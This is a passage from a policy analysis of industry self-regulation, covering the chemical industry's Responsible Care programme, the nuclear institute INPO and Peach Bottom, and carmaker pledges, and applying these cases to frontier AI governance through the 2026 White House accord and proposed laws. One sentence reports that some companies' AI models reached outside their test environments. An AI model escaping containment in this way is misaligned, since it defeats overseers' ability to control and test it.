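In 1996 the chemical association tried to strengthen its checks by introducing reviews by people from other companies in the industry, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of the law. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test of whether members kept a promise to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about those policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after the reviews began, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information.

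Research seems to have had more influence than the telephone calls. King later wrote that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for helping to improve the programme (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Asked about that work in 2002, an industry spokesman said the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

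Critics had asked for third-party certification, but researchers have not found that it worked. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at member and non-member plants before and after certification was introduced. Across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

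Members may have had less room to reduce accidents than pollution. Li and colleagues (2014) found that members no longer had a safety advantage over non-members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. Limited room for improvement cannot explain the pollution result, because members still had plenty of pollution to cut.

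A likelier explanation is that the auditors certified a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting targets, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. A company could have sound procedures and still set modest targets. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, measured chimney emissions and compared them with a legal limit. An AI auditor who confirms only that a company has a safety framework and follows its own procedures would repeat the chemical industry's mistake.

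Certification has worked better under ISO 14001, an international environmental standard that also certifies management systems. Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined thousands of American factories and found that those with better environmental records were more likely to adopt the standard, and that their records improved further afterwards. One possible reason for the difference is that ISO 14001 required certification from the start, which discouraged companies that expected to fail. Responsible Care imposed certification later, on members who had joined when the label required little of them.

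Studies that pool many programmes also give certification some support, but not much. Darnall and Sides tested whether certification matters in a 2008 meta-analysis of earlier studies. They found that members of voluntary environmental programmes did no better overall than non-members, and did worst relative to them in programmes that let members monitor themselves. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, drew on far more research, covering 103 studies of 23 programmes. They concluded that a programme's results depend on the rigour of its internal rules as a whole. Certification, as one of those rules, may achieve little if the standard is vague or failing has no consequences.

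### Inspectors from other power plants

On 28 March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the utilities that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Like the chemical association, it answered to the industry. By INPO's own account, its board was made up of twelve chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities.

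INPO differed from Responsible Care mainly in its plant inspections. Its teams, which included experienced staff from other utilities, watched people work and compared what they saw with the best practice elsewhere. By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. After each visit, the team presented its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO gave the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5.

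INPO kept the grades from the public but shared them with the industry's leaders. In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 study of the institute, Joseph Rees describes annual meetings where its president showed the chief executives how every plant had scored. The head of a badly run utility had to sit among people who knew how badly it was run, and knew that an accident at its plant could ruin them all. Public fear of nuclear power had the same effect as if the utilities had chosen to post one another's plants as hostages, in Schelling and Williamson's sense.

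INPO also had two stronger supports. The utilities' mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO, so they could hardly leave. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO and the NRC agreed in their *Memorandum of Agreement* to share operating experience and safety data. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

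### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of INPO's methods was Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the regulator on the company's behalf later that month.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
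| December 1985 | INPO calls standards "unacceptably low" and gives the plant the worst grade, 5 |
| January to April 1986 | Managers respond defensively; Pate writes to the chief executive and then meets him privately |
| June 1986 | The regulator also criticises the plant's management |
| October 1986 | INPO sees some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The regulator orders the plant to shut down because operators have been sleeping on duty |
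| September 1987 | INPO finds many of the same problems and returns the grade to 5 |

The company's own investigation found allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the months before the shutdown. Some had played video games, and one witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Supervisors and managers knew about the behaviour, according to NRC testimony (1988).

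INPO understood the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown, when it warned the chief executive about supervision and "culture". It blamed head office while the company was still blaming the operators. A regulator that checked only whether the plant followed written rules might have missed this. But INPO could not make the company act. Its inspectors also raised the plant's grade less than six months before the shutdown, when the sleeping may already have begun. The regulator learned of the sleeping from allegations, which it then confirmed.

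When INPO asked in December 1987 to see the interviews from the internal investigation, the company refused. It gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know the facts. INPO had to argue for access even though the government had already closed the plant, so a body without a regulator behind it might never have seen the interviews.

Pate then bypassed the executives and went to the board. Within weeks the company told the regulator that it accepted full responsibility, had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation and was looking for an outsider to run it. INPO's criticism probably shaped these changes, since the company promised to follow Pate's recommendations. But INPO had been making similar criticisms for three years, and they had much more effect once the company could not restart its reactors without permission.

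The regulator also tried persuasion for most of a year, and its chairman met the company's chief executive privately in November 1986. It succeeded only when it used a power that INPO did not have.

### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980, and none has melted down since Three Mile Island. Rees, who had studied INPO closely, credited it with much of the improvement. His account of how the institute put pressure on executives is persuasive, but it is harder to show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

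INPO's effect is hard to measure mainly because every utility joined, so researchers have no outsiders to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying chemicals instead. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and utilities had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns because an idle reactor earns nothing. Any of these could have reduced emergencies without INPO.

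The absence of meltdowns is weak evidence that self-policing works, because meltdowns are rare anyway. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 3,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the industry would still have a 37 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. An AI standards body would face the same difficulty. If no model causes a catastrophe in the body's first decade, that record will not settle whether supporters are right to credit the body or critics are right to credit luck.

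Other dangerous activities have become safer under different arrangements. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 blowout, gives the example of the US Navy. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After losing the USS Thresher, it introduced a strict certification system, and by the time of the commission's report it had not lost a certified submarine. Under this system, the managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third authority enforces the rules. The Navy improved safety without being policed by competitors, but it could give orders, which no industry association can do.

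The commission also reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. It attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. This fits the view that INPO worked partly because of the regulator behind it, but does not prove it.

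### How much AI companies have to fear from one another

The nuclear utilities of the 1980s were unusually well placed to cooperate. Most had a local monopoly and charged state-approved prices, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI companies compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson may reveal how a company trains its models.

The utilities had also already experienced a disaster, while AI companies still disagree about how likely one is. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. If he is right, each company has a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but this shared risk does not give it enough reason to maintain its own.

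Suppose five equally large AI companies would together lose $500 billion if any of them caused a disaster, through lost customers and strict new laws. One of them can gain $250 million by launching a model a month early, which raises the chance of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected cost to the industry, leaving out the victims' losses, is $500 million. The company bears only a fifth of that, $100 million, so it launches. The other four bear the remaining $400 million and would happily pay to stop it. In this example, shared exposure gives the companies a good reason to create a body that polices them, but each company still has a reason to disobey it.

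AI companies may also be less equally exposed than this. The public saw chemical companies as one industry, but it can tell AI companies apart. For example, the November 2026 statement that called an AI company unsafe named only Anthropic. If a rival's model caused a disaster, a company with a better reputation might lose some business to new regulation but gain some of the rival's customers. It would then have less to fear from the rival's carelessness, though more to gain from being careful itself.

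Politics could also weaken the exposure. The commission found that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, while utilities could build coal and gas plants instead. Governments that see AI as essential to their economies and armies may be less willing to stop it after an accident, and companies that expect this will be less afraid of an accident.

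An accident could also come from a developer that no American industry body can reach, such as a foreign company or someone who has modified a freely available model. INPO's members, by contrast, ran every commercial reactor in the country. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists differences that critics have raised, including that AI is digital and hard to detect and that people disagree about its risks. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it can show what will not work. One such lesson is that fear of a shared disaster, which helped INPO so much, will probably help an AI industry body less.

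### What an AI standards body would need

The table compares the two older schemes with the position of frontier AI companies, for which some people have now proposed a standards body.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO in the 1980s | Frontier AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between members | Ordinary competition | Very little | A close race |
| What the checks cover | Management practices | How well people run the plant | Mostly the company's own claims |
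| Who checks | The company, later joined by industry peers | INPO staff and people from other utilities | The company and assessors it chooses |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | All the chief executives, and rarely the regulator | The public, after redactions |
| What a bad company risks | Embarrassment | Closure by the regulator | Bad publicity and, in some states, legal penalties |

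An industry body for AI would have to be independent of the industry's lobbyists. In offshore oil, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and campaigned against regulation. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The government had adopted many of them as law, so the regulations had the same weakness. For years the institute also resisted a rule requiring every company to have a full safety management system, and the government introduced such a rule only after the blowout. A regulator that plans to adopt an AI body's standards should find out who wrote them and what else those people are paid to do.

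The body would also need inspectors. INPO could borrow engineers from other utilities, but no AI company would let a competitor's researchers read its training records. An AI body would have to employ permanent staff or use assessors such as METR, which already works with several companies. These inspectors would know less about current practice than a rival's engineers, but they could still warn companies about problems found at others. An inspector who had found the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms could have checked every other company for the same mistake within days, without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

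Inspectors should then grade results as well as procedures, because a company can have a perfect procedure for monitoring its misuse filters and still not notice that one is off. They could measure how often skilled testers get past the filters, or how many hours the company takes to notice that someone has switched one off. These measures are narrow, and companies would learn to do well on them, but a company could do well on the second only by noticing faster.

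Insurance could give companies a reason to join an industry body and stay in it, as it did for the utilities. Trout proposes that governments require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Each company would then pay part of the cost of the others' disasters, giving AI companies more of the shared exposure they lack. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, but he admits that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments intervene. Pricing would also be difficult because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. The insurer could start with requirements that do not depend on a precise price, such as making companies admit inspectors before it will cover them.

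The hardest choice is how much to tell the regulator. INPO kept its grades confidential because executives and staff are more open with inspectors who will not report them. It defended this separation in September 1989, when it complained to the regulator about what it saw as the inappropriate use of plant performance indicators for regulation (Taylor, 1989, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*). Its concern was reasonable, because people who expect a number to be used against them may start to manage the number instead of the plant. But complete confidentiality would leave a regulator with no more reason to believe AI companies than it has now.

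A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. The body could keep an ordinary bad grade private for, say, six months, but would have to tell the regulator if the company had not fixed the problem by then. Under this rule, INPO would have had to report Peach Bottom by the middle of 1986, nine months before the shutdown. The regulator already knew of serious problems there, but a formal report would have made it harder to keep relying on persuasion. AI models change faster than power plants, so the limit for AI might have to be weeks.

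Some of these powers would need a change in the law, or at least clear assurances from government, because competition authorities are wary of rivals who agree to delay products or to punish a company that refuses. An agreement to hold back dangerous models would do both. The chemical association gave up on serious penalties partly for this reason. An AI body could avoid much of the problem if it only inspected and reported, much as INPO did, and a public authority decided whether to delay a model. The American federal government does not yet have the power to stop a model.

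## Pledges made to governments under threat of regulation

A government that has no power to stop a model can still threaten to pass a law giving it that power. Companies may respond by promising part of what the law would require, because a promise leaves them freer than a law would and may persuade legislators that no law is necessary. Such a pledge can put safeguards in place years before a legislature would have acted. It can also spare an industry from regulation while requiring little of it. The outcome depends largely on how likely the law is, and on whether it stays likely after the companies have signed.

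### What each side can threaten

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this bargain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator and a polluting company negotiate over how much the company will clean up. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a clean-up, with a probability that both sides know. Either side can threaten to end the talks and leave the matter to the legislature. Both have a reason to settle, because a voluntary clean-up is cheaper. The company chooses its own methods, and the government doesn't have to pass and enforce a law.

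Let q be the probability of a law if the talks fail, L what the law would cost the company, and V the cost of what the regulator asks it to promise. The company agrees only if

V ≤ qL

The regulator likewise accepts a promise only if it is worth at least as much to the public as the chance that the law will pass.

Suppose a law would make an AI company hold back each new model for four months, costing it $1 billion in lost profit and $200 million in legal and administrative work. Waiting voluntarily would cost the company $250 million a month, with no legal or administrative work. Suppose also that the regulator values each month of waiting at $400 million in avoided harm, subtracts the company's costs from that benefit, and would have to spend $100 million to enforce the law.

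| Chance of the law if talks fail | Shortest wait the regulator would accept | Longest wait the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 1 month | 2.4 months |
| 90% | 1.8 months | 4.3 months |

With a 10 per cent chance of a law, the regulator can get at most about two weeks, but with a 90 per cent chance it might get slightly more than the law would have required, because the company would give up something to avoid the paperwork. Where the two sides settle between the two limits depends on which bargains better. Segerson and Miceli concluded that a voluntary agreement could protect the environment either better or worse than a law would.

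They also let the government offer a subsidy, which can make up for a weak threat. American AI companies want something similar from Washington, a single federal law to replace the growing number of state laws. A company that expects a mild federal law to free it from stricter state laws has no reason to fear a federal law, so a regulator gains nothing by threatening the company with one.

The figures apply only if the company keeps its word. The threat of legislation therefore has to last as long as the promise, because otherwise the company could sign, wait for legislators to lose interest and then do less than it promised. The regulator would then have given up its best chance of a law and received little in return.

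### A pledge as a way to avoid a law

A pledge can also change how likely a law is to pass. Suppose the invented law above has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and a company's well-publicised pledge would lower that to 20 per cent. The pledge would then be worth $360 million to the company, which is 30 per cent of $1.2 billion, even if it did nothing for safety. If the pledge cost $10 million to keep, the company's expected net gain would be $350 million.

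John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens have to spend time and money to organise a campaign for a law, and companies can discourage them by reducing pollution just enough that a campaign isn't worth the effort. The harder it is for citizens to organise, the less the companies have to do. In American data, the economists also found that companies cut toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups was growing, which they took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

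Avoiding a law in this way can benefit the public. Maxwell and colleagues describe conditions in which everyone gains because both sides save the cost of a political fight. But the citizens in their model can judge what the companies have done. People who cannot tell a real safeguard from a well-written promise may stop campaigning for a law and get very little in return.

### Two promises by carmakers

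In July 1998 the association of European carmakers promised the European Commission that the new cars its members sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25 per cent less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean makers promised to reach the same figure by 2009. The Commission had said it would propose a law if the industry fell short.

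The European makers reached their interim target for 2003, partly by selling more diesel cars. But the average for all makers fell only from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, a cut of roughly 17 per cent. The industry blamed safety rules that made cars heavier and buyers who wanted larger ones. By February 2007 the Commission had concluded that the industry would not keep its promise, and in April 2009 the EU adopted a law. It set an average of 130 grams, gave each manufacturer its own target, phased the targets in from 2012 to 2015, and charged up to €95 per car for each gram above the limit.

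Official emissions then fell to about 120 grams by 2015, a larger percentage cut in seven years than the pledge had produced in thirteen. The law probably caused part of the drop, along with fuel prices and national car taxes. But some of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars in 2015 used about 42 per cent more fuel on the road than in the official test, compared with about 9 per cent more in 2001. Carmakers had learned to do well on the test, and AI companies could do the same under any law that relies on a fixed set of tests.

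American regulators had more success with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver does not react to an obstacle. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the American market promised to make it standard on nearly all their light vehicles by September 2022. They made the promise to the federal road safety agency and to a research institute funded by insurers, which published each company's progress every year. Ten companies had reached the goal by 2020, and the industry had largely met it by 2023.

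| | Carbon dioxide in Europe | Automatic braking in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Promise made | July 1998 | March 2016 |
| Target | Average of 140 g/km by 2008 | Standard on nearly all light vehicles by September 2022 |
| Who was responsible | The association's members together | Each company |
| Result | About 154 g/km across all makers | Largely met |
| Law that followed | Adopted in 2009, applied from 2012 | Adopted in 2024, to apply from 2029 |

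Cost explains much of the difference. Carmakers already sold automatic braking as an option, buyers liked it, and the insurers' institute reserved its best safety awards for cars with it. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions required better engines or smaller, lighter cars, and carmakers earned more from large cars. The Commission estimated in 2007 that its 130-gram law would add about €1,300 to the price of an average car.

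Outsiders could also blame a company more easily for missing the American promise, because anyone could look up which companies had not yet fitted the brakes. In Europe, carbon dioxide was not hard to measure and the average was published every year, but the target belonged to the whole association, so no single company broke its word when the industry missed it. A maker that cut emissions quickly mostly helped its slower rivals meet the shared target. Na Li Dawson and Kathleen Segerson showed in a 2008 paper that such a collective promise can still succeed, because some companies may find it worthwhile to do the work even while others free-ride. The European result suggests that too few did.

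Two cases cannot show how much of the difference came from cost and how much from measurement. The American success also looks smaller compared with the later rule. The pledge required only that the system slow the car by a modest amount in tests at 12 and 25 miles an hour. Consumer groups had asked for a binding rule two months before the pledge, and the agency replied that a pledge would bring the technology to all cars three years sooner than a rule could. The pledge probably did speed up the basic version. But the 2024 rule, which Congress had ordered, requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Carmakers had kept the pledge, which was cheap to meet, but in January 2025 their main trade group sued to block the more expensive rule.

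For a regulator, the main problem with the European carmakers' promise was how long it took to fail. Eleven years passed between the promise and the law, and the law began to apply three years after that. An AI company can train several generations of models in the time Europe took to decide that its carmakers had failed. A legislature could shorten such a delay by passing the law at the start and having it take effect automatically if the companies miss the target.

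### When companies police themselves as promised

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines why some companies keep such promises and others do not. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lighter penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. The study examines which of the facilities that had committed to this self-policing went on to comply better with the law.

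Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had poor records or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. The last finding seems to contradict the idea that threats make pledges work.

The two findings about pressure are easier to reconcile if we separate a company's reasons for making a promise from its reasons for keeping it. A threat can make a company sign, but a company that signs only to escape a penalty may afterwards do only the minimum. Regular inspection gives it a continuing reason to do the work. Short and Toffel also think that heavy-handed threats can weaken a company's sense that it ought to comply. Their study was observational, so the facilities that regulators threatened may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture.

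In Segerson and Miceli's model, the threat is a law for a whole industry, while Short and Toffel studied threats against particular companies already subject to a law. AI companies face something closer to the first kind of threat, but they lack the regular inspections that made promises more reliable at the factories in the second study. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can support ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it. On that evidence, a regulator should expect less from promises made in an industry that nobody inspects.

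### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is the most prominent recent pledge by AI companies, and it followed several months of alarming incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models reached outside their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, are not on the list.

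The accord contains four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the federal AI task force in December. Stan gives the dates.

| Commitment | What the company promises | Deadline | Tied to a capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | No |
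| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 | No |
| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit | No |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | No |

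None of the four is an if-then commitment. The first comes closest, because a company has to monitor a model's capabilities to notice that it has crossed a threshold, and the accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. But the accord sets no capability level at which a company must add safeguards or hold a model back. A company could find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, report this to the board committee and release the model anyway. It would break the accord only if somebody classed the finding as a problem the company had to fix.

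The accord could still make existing safety frameworks more credible. If a company includes its thresholds and planned responses in its internal controls, the auditor will have to assess whether they work, and the board committee will hear about it if they do not. Each company decides whether to include them, but a regulator could ask each of the six for its roadmap in January and check whether it contains the thresholds from the company's framework.

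The December deadlines resemble the American braking pledge. They are cheap to meet, each company is responsible for its own, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. The companies will therefore probably meet most of them. A regulator should not infer from this that they would also keep a promise to delay a valuable model, which would cost far more and depend on the company's own judgement of the danger.

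A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that mislead the public. When reporters asked him why they should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

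### How likely a federal law is

The accord's signatories accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague but notes that it preserves the possibility of tougher federal rules. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start.

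But on the day the companies signed, the Senate declined to take up AI safety legislation. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. The Senate did not vote on the bill itself, and Warner said he would keep pushing for it.

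Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

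Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for the subject, said he shared the concern about AI safety. According to Roll Call, he objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws, and warned against rushing legislation. He said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

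Senators were also negotiating another draft, which went further than Warner's bill by letting the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Washington would have gained a power it lacks in exchange for the uniform rules that many companies want. But by the end of September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

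The companies thus signed the accord when the threat of a federal law looked weak. Trump opposed legislation, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised only that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel". A weak threat means a low q in the inequality, so Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that companies will pledge little, as they did in the accord.

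Other evidence suggests that the threat of regulation had not disappeared. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called the same day for mandatory testing before release. Three days later, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a catastrophe before the election. Companies must also comply with existing laws in Europe and several American states, whatever happens in Washington.

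A disaster could raise the chance of a law within days, and companies may take precautions partly to be well placed if that happens. Yet a threat that becomes serious only after a disaster does little to prevent the first one. A regulator could maintain the threat in the meantime by preparing a complete bill and announcing which missed deadlines would lead it to ask legislators to pass it.

### A standards body with legal powers

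Some proposals would combine rules written by the industry with powers granted by the government. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by mid-September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

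FINRA is a private organisation, but it has powers that the chemical and nuclear industries' bodies lacked. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. An expelled brokerage can no longer do business with the public. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's members cannot easily weaken the rules or leave when the rules become inconvenient.

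An AI version would keep technical experts in charge of tests that change every few months, while a public authority could stop them from writing rules that suit only the industry. Mark Thomas made a similar case before Hassabis did, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). He argues that competition prevents companies from being safe on their own, citing Anthropic's abandoned commitment as an example. He wants the industry to write binding rules under government oversight, as financial firms do.

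A purely voluntary body would lack what makes FINRA effective. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed standards for measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, a duty to fix the faults and a clear division of responsibilities. Without a law, a company could still launch a model that had failed the body's test.

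Legal powers would not guarantee good inspections either. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the financier Allen Stanford's fraud. FINRA oversees thousands of brokerages, so none dominates it. An AI body, by contrast, would have perhaps six important members, each with far more money and expertise than the body, and it could hardly expel one without disrupting the whole economy. Its public overseer would need enough experts of its own to notice if the members were making the tests too easy.

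Elon Musk has suggested a less formal arrangement in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and a company might refuse to show an unreleased model to a competitor. A neutral body could have rivals' experts design the tests without giving those experts access to the models.

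### The argument over pledges and law

Supporters of the accord see it as a sensible way to begin. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Londono (2026) says in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord charts a path towards a standard of self-regulation. He considers it "in many ways a positive step" but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Because nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best, one advantage of starting with a pledge is that a company can replace a useless test within weeks, while a legislature may need years to repeal one.

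Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued shortly before the companies signed the accord that self-regulation is not enough. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* stresses the need to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. He had set out part of this reasoning in *With AI we need both competition and safety*, a 2024 Brookings piece written with Blair Levin. It calls for an enforceable agreement on safety standards that apply to everyone, and warns that without one some companies will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences.

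The carmakers' record supports Wheeler on promises that are hard to keep and Londono on those that are easy to keep. A pledge can spread a safeguard that companies are nearly ready to adopt, even before a regulator has finished drafting a rule, but it is much less likely to make a company give up something valuable. The two positions are also compatible if the pledge comes first and a law follows, provided the pledge does not remove the pressure for the law.

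Some of the companies now ask for legislation. OpenAI supports a bipartisan House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei went further in his November essay, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

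That request counts against the view that companies make pledges only to avoid regulation. But a company can support a law in general and still lobby for weak wording. Asking for a strong law is also less risky when Congress is unlikely to pass one. A regulator would learn more from the amendments a company proposes than from its public statements of support.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had treated the September accord as a success, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). His concern has a solid basis in economics, because safety staff, audits and legal advice cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue but might keep a small competitor out of the market. Anthropic already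 does much of what Amodei wants the law to require, so his plan would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does not.

How far Sacks's objection applies depends on the details of the law. A rule that covered only developers above a high threshold of spending or capability would spare most small companies and fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals. A compulsory wait before using a new model would also hurt the leading developer most. But mandatory assessments can end up covering smaller developers if legislators set the threshold too low or fail to raise it as computing becomes cheaper. Legislators could answer much of the objection by letting an independent body set the threshold, and by giving small developers and users a say in the rules alongside the companies that asked for them.

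## Laws that hold a company to its published framework

Legislators who do not know which tests and safeguards an AI company should use can still require it to follow the ones it has chosen. The company writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty without the legislature having to decide how much risk from a model is acceptable. But the duty is only as strict as the framework's wording, which the company can usually change.

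Older laws can bind a company too. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive statements, so a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may break the law even if it was never required to adopt the safeguard. Securities law similarly covers false statements to investors. A government can also demand safety promises in return for a permission the company needs, and the company cannot then change those promises on its own.

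### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the first American law that binds AI companies to their own frameworks. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the computing limit. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to update these definitions.

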